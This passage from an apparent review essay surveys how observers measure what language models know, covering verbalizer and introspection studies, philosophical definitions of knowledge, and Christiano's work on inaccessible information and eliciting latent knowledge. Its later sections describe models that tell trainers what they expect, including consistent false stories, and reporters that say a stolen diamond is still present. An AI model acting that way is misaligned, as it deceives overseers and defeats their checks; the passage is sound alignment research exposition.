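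Epiplexity is less suitable for measuring how much *true* information an observer gets. An observer can learn plenty of structure from a model that repeats the same misconceptions in thousands of replies. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Their simpler estimate, which is calculated similarly to excess description length, is also typically several times larger than their more rigorous one, so it is better for ranking data sets than for stating how many bits an observer learned.

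### Running the observer without the model

The most important control is to give the same observer the same questions without the model's replies. Human observers can't forget what they have read, so this takes two groups, or one group that answers before seeing the replies. A language model acting as the observer can start afresh each time, but removing the replies also shortens its prompt. This could affect its accuracy, since Gekhman and colleagues found that meaningless filler can make a model more accurate. A fairer control would replace the replies with text of the same length, such as the model's replies about unrelated bands.

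An observer that learns from examples needs another check, because it may pick up patterns in the examples. The experimenter can shuffle the right answers among the questions, retrain the observer and test it on new questions. It should do no better than guessing based only on how common each answer is. If it does better, information is probably leaking from the training questions into the test. The observer's score on the shuffled *training* questions shows how much it can memorise.

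Observers that read hidden states need one more control, in which they are given only the text the model was processing. A hidden state contains much of that text, so an observer may recover the question from it and answer from its own knowledge. The facts in the answer would then seem to come from the hidden state, when it had supplied only the question.

### Whether descriptions of hidden states come from the model

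In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used these controls to test *verbalizers*, language models that receive another model's hidden states and describe them in words. They call information privileged if an observer can get it only by inspecting the model's internals. They tested two methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into an otherwise ordinary prompt. LIT inserts the hidden states for a whole text into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them.

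The first tests used facts about the real world, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better than either method. Results varied by topic, with LIT beating the text-only control on questions about athletes and losing to it on questions about the origins of foods. Because a model can pass these tests without seeing any hidden states, passing them doesn't show that a verbalizer reads facts from those states.

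In another experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. When the model had the hidden states for the whole text, this worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. The hidden states therefore contained enough of the question for a verbalizer to answer from its own knowledge, although this doesn't prove that the verbalizers did so.

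To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on hundreds of biographies and interviews about each. In one version, the details suited the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In a second, they shuffled the details, so he came from France and liked skiing. In a third, they made up both the names and the details, as with Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, whose favourite sport is Zephyrball.

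| Invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that suit the name | 11 | 42 | 42 |
| Shuffled details | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Made-up names and details | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of favourite board games that Llama 3.1 8B identified correctly.*

The second row shows that LIT wasn't reading the target model's knowledge, even though its score on the first row is far above the text-only control. LIT had apparently been guessing from the names, and did better than the control partly because its training had taught it to give short answers. Patchscopes still got 27% after the shuffle, but it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and counted as right if any of them was. With that many guesses and a limited number of popular board games, it could be right by chance. When Li and colleagues marked the answers about the shuffled people against the *original*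 details, the verbalizers scored higher than against the details the target model had learned.

A follow-up with 200 made-up people tested whether the zeros in the last row meant that the hidden states lacked the details. The verbalizers again scored zero, even after LIT's verbalizer had learned about the same made-up world. A linear probe, trained on 160 of the people and tested on the other 40, averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. So the hidden states contained at least some of the information, and a very simple observer could use it when a language model couldn't.

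The test was hard for verbalizers because the text that produced the hidden states was only "My name is" followed by the person's name. Little in that text would lead a model to compute the person's favourite board game. This may be why Cywiński and colleagues, whose tasks required the target model to use its secret, got better results. The two studies are compatible. An observer can learn something new from hidden states, but a fluent description of those states is poor evidence that this has happened.

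### How much data a model is worth

Bits are hard to interpret, and Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a more practical unit. They ask how many real examples an ordinary statistical method would need to predict as well as the language model does. If e(N) is the method's expected error after training on N examples, the model's *equivalent sample size* is

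N* = smallest N for which e(N) ≤ the language model's error

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They gave it details about a respondent, such as age, job, education and family, and asked it to predict something else about that person. The survey data came out in October 2024 and GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the answers. They compared GPT-4 with a regularised regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

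| Outcome | GPT-4's error | At least this many examples (regression) | At least this many examples (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% | 1 | 1 |

*The sample sizes are lower bounds at 95% confidence. The wage error is a root-mean-square error and the others are shares of wrong predictions.*

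GPT-4's error was about the same for smoking as for home ownership, but the sample sizes are very different. If, say, 13% of people smoke, someone who predicts that nobody does is wrong only 13% of the time, so an error of 23% is unimpressive. Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 provides essentially no predictive value for smoking, but a lower bound of one only means they couldn't show that it provides any.

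This measure accounts well for information in the question, because the statistical methods get the same details about each respondent as GPT-4. If an answer is easy to predict from those details, the methods need few examples to match GPT-4, so its equivalent sample size is small. But the result depends on the prompt and on the method chosen for comparison. A clumsy prompt would lower GPT-4's equivalent sample size without changing what it had learned.

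The measure also works only where examples resemble each other. A statistical method can learn from 600 households who tends to own a home, but it can't learn which band Bobby Paterson formed from data about other bassists. If a model knows many such facts, the method may never match it, however many examples it gets, and Gao and colleagues then define the equivalent sample size as infinite. An infinite value correctly indicates that the model has information the method can't learn, but it doesn't measure how much.

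The same approach could measure how much a model contributes to an observer. The experimenter would let one observer consult the model and give another real examples instead, then find out how many examples the second needs to perform as well as the first.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than an observer can

So far we have asked what an observer can learn about the world from a model. We can also ask whether the model has information about *itself* that an observer couldn't get from its behaviour. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a model by asking it.

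In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, for example what the second character of their output would be for a given prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself.

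A model could predict the second character of its answer to a prompt by working out the answer and reading off that character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts this as privileged access because nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. An observer with a copy of the weights could do even better by running the copy and reading its reply. Privileged access therefore makes sense only relative to an observer who lacks the weights.

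Song and colleagues object that the second model may have done worse simply because it was a different model. Models with different training data tend to make different predictions, and training one on some examples of the other's behaviour may not remove the difference. Their study of grammar controlled for this by including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. One model's stated judgements matched another's probabilities better when the two were similar, but a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict.

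Two models can also agree because both give the right answer, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with nonsense sentences and strings of random words. The models had to choose between two next words, neither of which was correct. The models still showed no special access to their own probabilities. This doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning and asked about probabilities instead of outputs. They also acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently.

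Fine-tuning doesn't reliably give a model an advantage in predicting itself either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each model trained on its own behaviour and, in a separate run, on the other's. The training helped a lot, but each model learned to predict the other just as well as the other learned to predict itself.

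*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a version of the comparison that needs no training. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Other models make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. Since a high temperature tends to produce odd sentences, a model can often guess correctly without access to its own settings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, the models judged their own temperatures no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

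The best evidence that a model has some access to its own hidden states comes from changing those states directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Lindsey, who added a pattern associated with a concept, such as writing in capitals, while the model processed a simple question. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model named the concept in only some trials. The prompt contained no trace of the concept, so an observer who read only the prompt would have had no evidence of it. However, noticing an artificial disturbance may differ from reporting on ordinary computations.

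*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that training can teach a model to report certain low-level internal signals. It also finds that the components that detect disturbances take part in these reports, so detecting disturbances and reporting signals may be related abilities. But the paper does not settle whether models have privileged access before such training, and notes that a proper test would train a different model to make the same predictions.

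*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier results as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each can use the concepts it has learned. It adds that this doesn't require them to be aware of how they process information. This interpretation is plausible for Binder and colleagues' results, but it fits less well with the cases where a second model did just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes more cautiously that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

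Most of these studies compare the model's accuracy with the observer's, the kind of subtraction Hewitt and colleagues warn about. A model might predict itself no more accurately than an observer does but be right in different cases, and its reports would then still be useful to the observer. Researchers could test this by giving the observer the model's predictions about itself and checking whether the observer's predictions improve. Two imperfect predictors often do better together than either does alone, so the test would need a control in which the observer receives a second observer's predictions instead.

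## Whether there is one fact about what a model knows

Researchers can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it knows something. Suppose they test an invented model on the fact that Bobby Paterson was the bassist of Love and Money. They run each test ten times and get these results:

| What the model has to do | Right answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Continue the Wikipedia article with the bassist's name | 10 |
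| Name Paterson's band when a user asks in a chat | 2 |
| Pick his band from a list of four | 9 |
| Say whether he ever played in a Scottish band | 3 |
| Name his band in a dialogue where a music historian answers | 8 |
| Name his band in a dialogue where a ten-year-old answers | 0 |

The model knows the fact if succeeding in one context is enough, because it completes the article correctly every time. It doesn't know the fact if it has to succeed in every ordinary context, because it fails in chat. WikiProfile keeps both standards by testing encoding and knowledge separately. Whether the model knows the fact also depends on whether it has to produce the answer or only recognise it, since it does well when choosing from a list and badly without one.

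Another choice is whether knowing a fact includes knowing what follows from it. Paterson played in Love and Money, who were Scottish, so the model should say that Paterson played in a Scottish band, but it does worse than chance. It may have failed to connect the two facts, or it may not know where the band came from.

The last two rows depend on whose answer the model is predicting. Few ten-year-olds have heard of Paterson, so a model that imitates one well should get this question wrong, and its score of zero isn't evidence that it lacks the fact. But the assistant in an ordinary chat is also a kind of character that developers have trained the model to play, so its two right answers may not represent the model any better than the historian's eight.

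With two options for each of these four choices, there are already 16 possible definitions, and nobody has set a pass mark yet.

### Five definitions from philosophy

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They objected to the common practice of saying a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in one blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __". A model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

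They illustrated some of the definitions with Llama 3 8B and the statement that platypuses are mammals. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists whether they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | A model knows a true statement if | Llama 3 on platypuses | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is confident of the statement and all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Doesn't know | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
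| Justified true belief | It is confident of the statement, and has a justification such as sound reasoning | Knows | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in its store of knowledge | Not tested | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | It is confident of the statement only because it aims at the truth | Not tested | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | It is probably right about the statement and the relevant things that follow | Knows | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

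Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the model listed features that platypuses share with other mammals and noted that they lack some, which counts as a justification. The model passes the predictive definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true.

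The true-belief definition is far too strict if taken literally. Llama 3's three answers can't all be true, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that Berlin is not in Germany. So under this definition, Llama 3 doesn't know where Berlin is. Most people wouldn't know either, because nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs.

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two professions prefer different definitions. This holds for the true-belief definition, but both groups liked the virtue definition at least as much as any other. The virtue definition is also among the hardest to test. They suggest checking whether a model can tell reliable training sources from unreliable ones, and call the general problem open. Their survey also left out the requirement to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs, so the computer scientists who accepted the true-belief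 definition may not accept the version with that requirement.

In a survey of 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers, 11% of the philosophers (roughly six people) said that language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said that models could know things in theory.

### Knowledge relative to a way of reading it out

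Perhaps we can't say what a model knows without specifying how we will get the information out, just as we can't say whether a safe is secure without knowing who is trying to open it. This fits the experimental results well. A model's score under the ranking definition depends on the scoring method, and usable information depends on the observer.

On this view, what a model knows also depends on the chosen pass mark. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's probability of success. A task is out of reach if the probability is practically zero, and the model can do it reliably if the probability is above a chosen threshold. The invented model's 20% success rate in chat is neither practically zero nor above most thresholds that a user would accept. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a stable pattern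 across groups of similar questions, so a single answer can't establish whether a model has a capability.

A complicated enough reader can get any answer out of anything, which is a problem for the view that knowledge is relative to a reader. A program that contains a table of bassists could "read" the answer Love and Money from the digits of pi. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a realistic version of this problem. If translating a model's internal states into human concepts requires a translator more complex than the model itself, the translator can easily make up the structure that researchers hope to find. Anyone who holds the reader-relative view therefore has to limit what the reader may add, and people can disagree about that limit just as they disagreed about the word "know".

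### What a model would do if it tried

A dispositional view treats a model's knowledge as a matter of what the model would do under suitable conditions, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights compute, so they count the prompt and the sampling method among the conditions.

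A model counts as "trying" to add 23 and 34 if its answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when someone rewords the question. The quotation marks are there because this definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. If a user tells the model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, its answer will be correct. But it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

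To test whether a model has an ability, an evaluator asks it many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers where the model wasn't trying, and checks whether it reliably gets the rest right under at least one set of conditions. This method handles the ten-year-old well. The child would say "dunno" about any bassist, so that answer doesn't count as a failed attempt.

Harding and Sharadin don't count memorised answers as evidence of a general ability. In their example, a man who has memorised which Ming vases are fake can recognise those vases but may not be able to detect forgeries. But an evaluator testing for a single fact is looking for memory. Their test still applies if the evaluator substitutes other bassists, which is the same check that catches BERT's "bishop" prompt.

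The phrase "there are conditions" is very permissive. If the prompt contains a table of bassists and their bands, a model will pass the test on Paterson even if its training text never mentioned him. Harding and Sharadin would count a model surrounded by especially complex software as a new model, but a table in a prompt isn't complex. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that supply the ability, which would rule out the table, though someone still has to judge which prompts do that.

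Discarding answers can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model answers "The Beatles" for 90 bassists out of 100 and names the right band for the other ten. The 90 answers don't depend on the bassist, so the evaluator discards them and finds a success rate of 100%. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, which is a good reason to always report how many answers remain after discarding.

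They also allow claims about a particular setting. People who use a chat product can usually change only the prompt, so a test of what they could get from the model should vary only the prompt. Someone who has the weights can change much more. The suitable conditions then depend on who wants to know, which brings the dispositional view close to the relative one.

### An internal mark of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings. However, researchers who have the model's weights can inspect everything it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein would therefore credit a model with beliefs if it internally marks statements as true or false and those marks affect what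 it writes.

They set four requirements, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on settled questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** a statement and its negation get opposite marks, and two wordings of the same statement get the same mark.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the marks works for every subject.
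- **Use:** the marks help to determine the output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments showed why accuracy isn't enough. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023 were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Farquhar and colleagues showed that coherence isn't enough either, using probes that learned an invented character's opinion.

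In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked some right answers first even though the models never produced them in 1,000 samples. If a model must use information for it to count as a belief, these answers show beliefs only if the signal the probe detected affects what the models write. Researchers could test this by altering the signal and checking whether the output changes.

These standards may be too demanding for ordinary facts. A model could link thousands of bassists to their bands without having any general mark of truth. It would name Paterson's band every time, but by these standards it would have no belief about him. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may fail their standards, and think that describing such models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. But saying that the model knows who played in which band would still help someone predict its answers about bassists.

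### Denying that models know anything

Sceptics think the word "know" doesn't apply to language models at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote a 2022 argument by Shanahan that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply defeats the argument as stated, but it shows only that a system trained to predict *could* track the truth.

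*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument for the other side. Models correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic will reject the step from answering correctly to knowing, since a good text predictor would produce the correct answer whether or not it knew it.

The same paper raises a more serious problem. Truth is the standard for beliefs, so a false belief is always defective. When the invented model gives the ten-year-old's wrong answer, the answer is false, but it may be a good prediction of what a ten-year-old would say. If accurate prediction is the only standard for a model's internal states, they may not be beliefs, however much information about bands they contain. This is a better sceptical argument than Shanahan's, though it applies most clearly to base models. Developers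 also reward true answers during post-training, which gives the assistant's replies a standard closer to truth.

### Knowledge that lowers the loss

Some alignment researchers need a working definition of knowledge because they want to train models to report what they know. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the picture may look normal. If the system predicts this picture because it has worked out that the thief will tamper with the camera, it seems to know about the tampering, and the researchers want it to say so when asked.

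Christiano counts a model as knowing the value of X only if it behaves differently depending on X to achieve a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces. An unused trace of X in the hidden states doesn't count. He said this definition "definitely isn't well-defined", and called it the main way in which the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is not well-defined.

The report lists seven informal signs that a model knows X. For example, some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with X, and the loss is lower because of that correlation. Other signs are that X is something in the world, that the question refers to it unambiguously, and that the model understands how people talk about it. The report doesn't present these signs as necessary, and it leaves the final verdict to human judgement.

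Their defence is that every training method they considered failed in cases where the model obviously knew the answer, so they could leave the borderline cases for later. This is reasonable when looking for clear failures. It helps less with proving that no method can work because, as Christiano says, such arguments often rely on cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows the answer.

The definition fits the camera example better than the Bobby Paterson example. Tampering happens in some videos and not in others, so a researcher can check whether the computation changes with it. Paterson's band never changes, so the researcher can't run the same check. Showing that a model trained on a different article would behave differently isn't enough, because the same is true of almost anything that affected its training. It makes more sense to compare bassists and ask whether the model's computation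 links each one to the right band, and whether that link improves its predictions. By that standard, the invented model probably knows the fact, even though it usually fails to state it in a chat, because the link between the band and the bassist lets it complete the article.

### Everything the best Go program knows

Another online discussion started with a challenge to know everything the best Go program knows about Go. One commenter asked what this would include if the program could do more computing. The best program might be an instruction to train a system like AlphaZero for a million years and use it to play. The commenter would know more about Go than this program does before it runs, but less than it would afterward.

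The person who posed the challenge replied that the program knows whatever the trained system knows, and that it certainly knows the rules. A later commenter rejected this, arguing that the procedure that produces a good player needn't know anything, just as evolution produced animals without knowing what dying is. The commenter defined knowing X as having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which one can extract X fairly easily.

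Language models that think before they answer raise the same question. Suppose a model can't give the product of two six-digit numbers straight away but gets it right after a page of working. It is unclear whether a page of working still counts as "fairly easily". The model can work out the product without having stored it, which it can't do with the name of Paterson's band. So for anything a model can derive, a claim about what it knows should include a limit on computing time.

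People also disagreed about whether the challenge was realistic. Much of what a strong player knows may be like an athlete's instincts, which are hard to turn into statements. The challenger thought statements such as "in this case, that move is a good idea" could cover them, but expected the task to take at least ten person-years.

### Which disagreements are only about words

One participant in the Go discussion suggested restating the challenge without the word "know", which is a good way to test whether a dispute is verbal. Everyone can accept the table of results for the invented model. One person may say the model knows the fact because it completes the article, and another may say it doesn't because it fails in a chat. If they make the same predictions about every further question, they disagree only about the word "know".

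The choice of word can still lead to bad decisions. If the fact is a step in making a weapon, an evaluator should assume that a determined user will try the article's opening, the historian and a list of candidates, and should not be reassured that the model gave only two right answers out of ten in a chat. If the fact is the safe dose of a medicine, a patient who asks once should treat the same model as not knowing it. A developer who wants to remove the fact has to check that the model can no longer recognise it, and a developer who wants the model to state it more often needs to know whether it is already stored. These people can use different definitions without contradicting each other, but it is a mistake to answer one of their questions with evidence about another.

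Some disagreements remain even when people stop using the word "knows". If a model has a single internal mark of truth, a probe trained on geography should also work on medicine, and changing the mark should change the model's answers on both subjects. Someone who thinks models have only separate habits for separate subjects would expect both tests to fail. The answer matters for detecting lies, which requires distinguishing a model that marks its own answer as false while writing it from one that can't recall the right answer.

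Researchers could run a similar experiment on the change of speaker by reading the invented model's hidden states while it writes the historian's answer and again while it writes the ten-year-old's. If the same signal marks Love and Money as correct both times, and also affects the answers when the model speaks as itself, it would make sense to talk about what the model knows apart from the character it is playing. If the signal changes with the speaker, there may be no fact about what the model knows beyond what each character knows.

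## How far a stronger observer could go

So far the outside observers have been voting rules, small classifiers and other language models. Shlomi's alien would reason better than these, perhaps much better. Nobody has such an observer to test, so claims about how much it could infer rest on thought experiments and definitions.

The most optimistic of these is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by a writer on artificial intelligence. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and people on Earth read the pattern as a message. The first part, about half a megabyte, takes a month and a half to arrive. People notice that each group of 32 bits resembles both the next group and the one 512 places later, which suggests a picture. After years of work, they conclude that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, from which they work out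 much of the physics of the senders' world. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky argues that people use very little of the evidence they have. He claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though it might not consider it the most likely one.

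He accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks the limit is much further away than people imagine. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while the main equation of general relativity fits on one line.

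His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives the shorter ones more weight:

initial weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

The reasoner then drops the programs that get the data wrong, which would take infinite computing power. If two programs both reproduce the apple's fall exactly but one is 20 bits longer, the longer one starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, and this ratio stays the same as long as both fit the data. This ideal reasoner considers every computable theory, including general relativity, before the first frame arrives. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore nearly trivial unless the frames also provide some evidence for general relativity.

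titotal (2023), a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that they don't. He accepts that the first few frames would teach an observer a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the observer could infer that there are objects and that space has three dimensions, and a third frame would let it consider acceleration. But the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty, and no frame shows that masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the attraction is

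F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too low, apparently because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass. This doesn't hurt his argument. In ten seconds each apple would still move little more than a billionth of a metre, and by his estimate a gentle breeze pushes it with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. If anything, a video of two apples falling side by side is slight evidence that they *don't* attract each other.

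Other explanations fit the video at least as well. The camera may be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground may exert a constant force on everything, or falling may simply be what objects do. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Physicists ruled out the alternatives with purpose-built equipment, such as the balance Cavendish used to measure the attraction between metal balls. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass in his illustrations are computer graphics made without any law of gravity, so an observer that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

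titotal is right about the evidence, although one of his alternatives is closer to general relativity than he suggests. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed, accelerating spaceship can't tell the acceleration from gravity. An observer that noticed this might well go on to invent the theory, as Yudkowsky says, but it would have no more reason to believe it than before.

In *That Alien Message*, people also have to think of the right kind of theory before they can test it. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, commenters considered a program that finds physical laws in data. One objected that its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities, knowing this would help. Another, apparently Yudkowsky, agreed that the program didn't support his claim and called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

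### What more intelligence can't fix

The apple raises three separate obstacles, and all of them also apply to an observer of a language model.

| Obstacle | Falling apple | Language model | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | The attraction between two apples is too weak to change a pixel | The training text never mentioned Bobby Paterson | Another source |
| Too little computation | The frames contain a pattern that takes too long to find | The weights link Paterson to his band in a form the observer can't decode in time | More time or a better method |
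| Several hypotheses fit equally well | Gravity and an accelerating spaceship look the same | The replies are the same whether the writers were right or shared a mistake | An experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results |

A smarter observer can find better methods and think of better experiments, but it can't use evidence that isn't there.

An observer of a language model can experiment by sending any prompt it likes, which is a large advantage over someone watching an apple. The training text also describes experiments that people have already done. Shlomi's alien could learn about general relativity by asking GPT-3 about Mercury's orbit, instead of deducing the theory from an apple. But the alien can experiment only on the model, so it may still miss a mistake shared by everyone who wrote the training text.

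### What Alice says and what she thinks

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case where a model has information that the people training it can't get out. Suppose they train a model to predict what Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may keep track of what she is thinking. But it was trained only to predict her words, so it may be unable to answer questions about her thoughts.

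Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can reach it through some combination of checking and transfer, two routes that Rohin Shah summarises in the Alignment Newsletter. People can check a model's predictions, such as by comparing them with what Alice says, and train the model on the difference. Transfer occurs when a model trained on information that people can check also supplies information it wasn't trained on. For example, a model trained to predict what will happen within a day may also be good at predicting a month ahead. People can then use what they have obtained to check further claims. Information is *inaccessible* if people can't reach it through any series of these steps.

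Alice's thoughts seem to be inaccessible. Nobody can check a claim about them against the thoughts themselves. Transfer is also unlikely, because a model that predicts speech would need extra machinery to describe her thoughts in words, and predicting speech doesn't require that machinery. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) lists more of Christiano's examples. People can check what their computer screen shows but may not be able to tell whether someone has compromised the computer. They can tell whether they are coughing, but not what their immune system is doing.

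Whether a fact is accessible depends on who is checking. A scanner that could read thoughts would make Alice's accessible. A stronger observer would therefore face fewer inaccessible facts, unless the model also grew stronger and built up more of them.

The obvious remedy is to train the model on questions about Alice's thoughts anyway. The trainer rewards correct answers where it can check them, and plausible, consistent answers where it can't. Christiano's worry is that this may produce what he calls the *instrumental policy*. If L(x, y) is the loss that the trainer assigns to answer y on question x, then

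instrumental answer to x = the y with the lowest L(x, y)

A model with this policy only needs to predict how the trainer will react, not describe Alice's thoughts. Its training gives it plenty of practice at predicting the trainer's reactions.

In an invented example, the trainer asks a model 90 questions about what Alice said and ten about what she thought. An honest model answers all 100 correctly, but Alice hides her feelings well, so the trainer misjudges her on three questions and marks those answers wrong. The honest model scores 97, while a model that gives the answers the trainer expects scores 100. If the trainer never misjudged Alice, both models would score 100, so the scores still wouldn't favour honesty. Consistency checks don't solve this, because a model that anticipates them can tell a consistent false story.

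Christiano also gives some reasons for hope. A weak model may not understand its trainer well enough to follow the instrumental policy. That policy also seems to require more computation, since the model has to figure out the truth and then decide what to say. Training that favoured using less computation might therefore make honesty more likely, but Christiano expects that insisting on the model that uses the least would also make it less capable.

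### A model that predicts the planets

Flint illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a neural network that predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint presumes the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are surely the most compact way to predict so far ahead. But nobody can read the laws off the network's weights. If people train the network to describe the laws in words, they have no correct description to compare its answers with, so they end up rewarding descriptions that are short and sound plausible.

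One commenter reasonably doubted that the network would have discovered Newton's laws, because people have predicted positions in the sky since ancient times without them. A few hundred days cover only about a thirtieth of Saturn's orbit, and a smooth curve would fit that stretch well. If the network has only learned such curves, it has no laws to report. People could test this by giving it the first few positions of a new comet, where curves learned from the planets would be little help.

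Newton's laws are also easier to check than Alice's thoughts. People could give a description of the network to someone who has never used it and measure how much that person's predictions improve. This improvement is the description's usable information. An explanation that only sounded plausible would fail the test, but a false theory that predicts well would pass, so a description that passes is useful but may not be true.

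Flint sees the problem as a general argument against building AI by search, where developers choose a measure of success and look for a network that scores well on it. He prefers design, where engineers understand why each part works, as they do with aeroplanes and microwaves. Christiano replied in the comments that search currently works much better than design in AI, though he is more hopeful about design if AI systems can do the designing.

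Another commenter pointed out that design might not remove the problem. Once a well-understood system has read a book, it contains ideas its designers didn't put there. Language models are already a bit like this, because their developers understand the training procedure far better than the weights it produces.

### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a 2021 report, illustrates this difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system uses its predictor to forecast the camera's video under many plans, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. That plan may involve tampering with the camera.

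To find out, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal model of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

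| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Gone | Still there | Not reliably |

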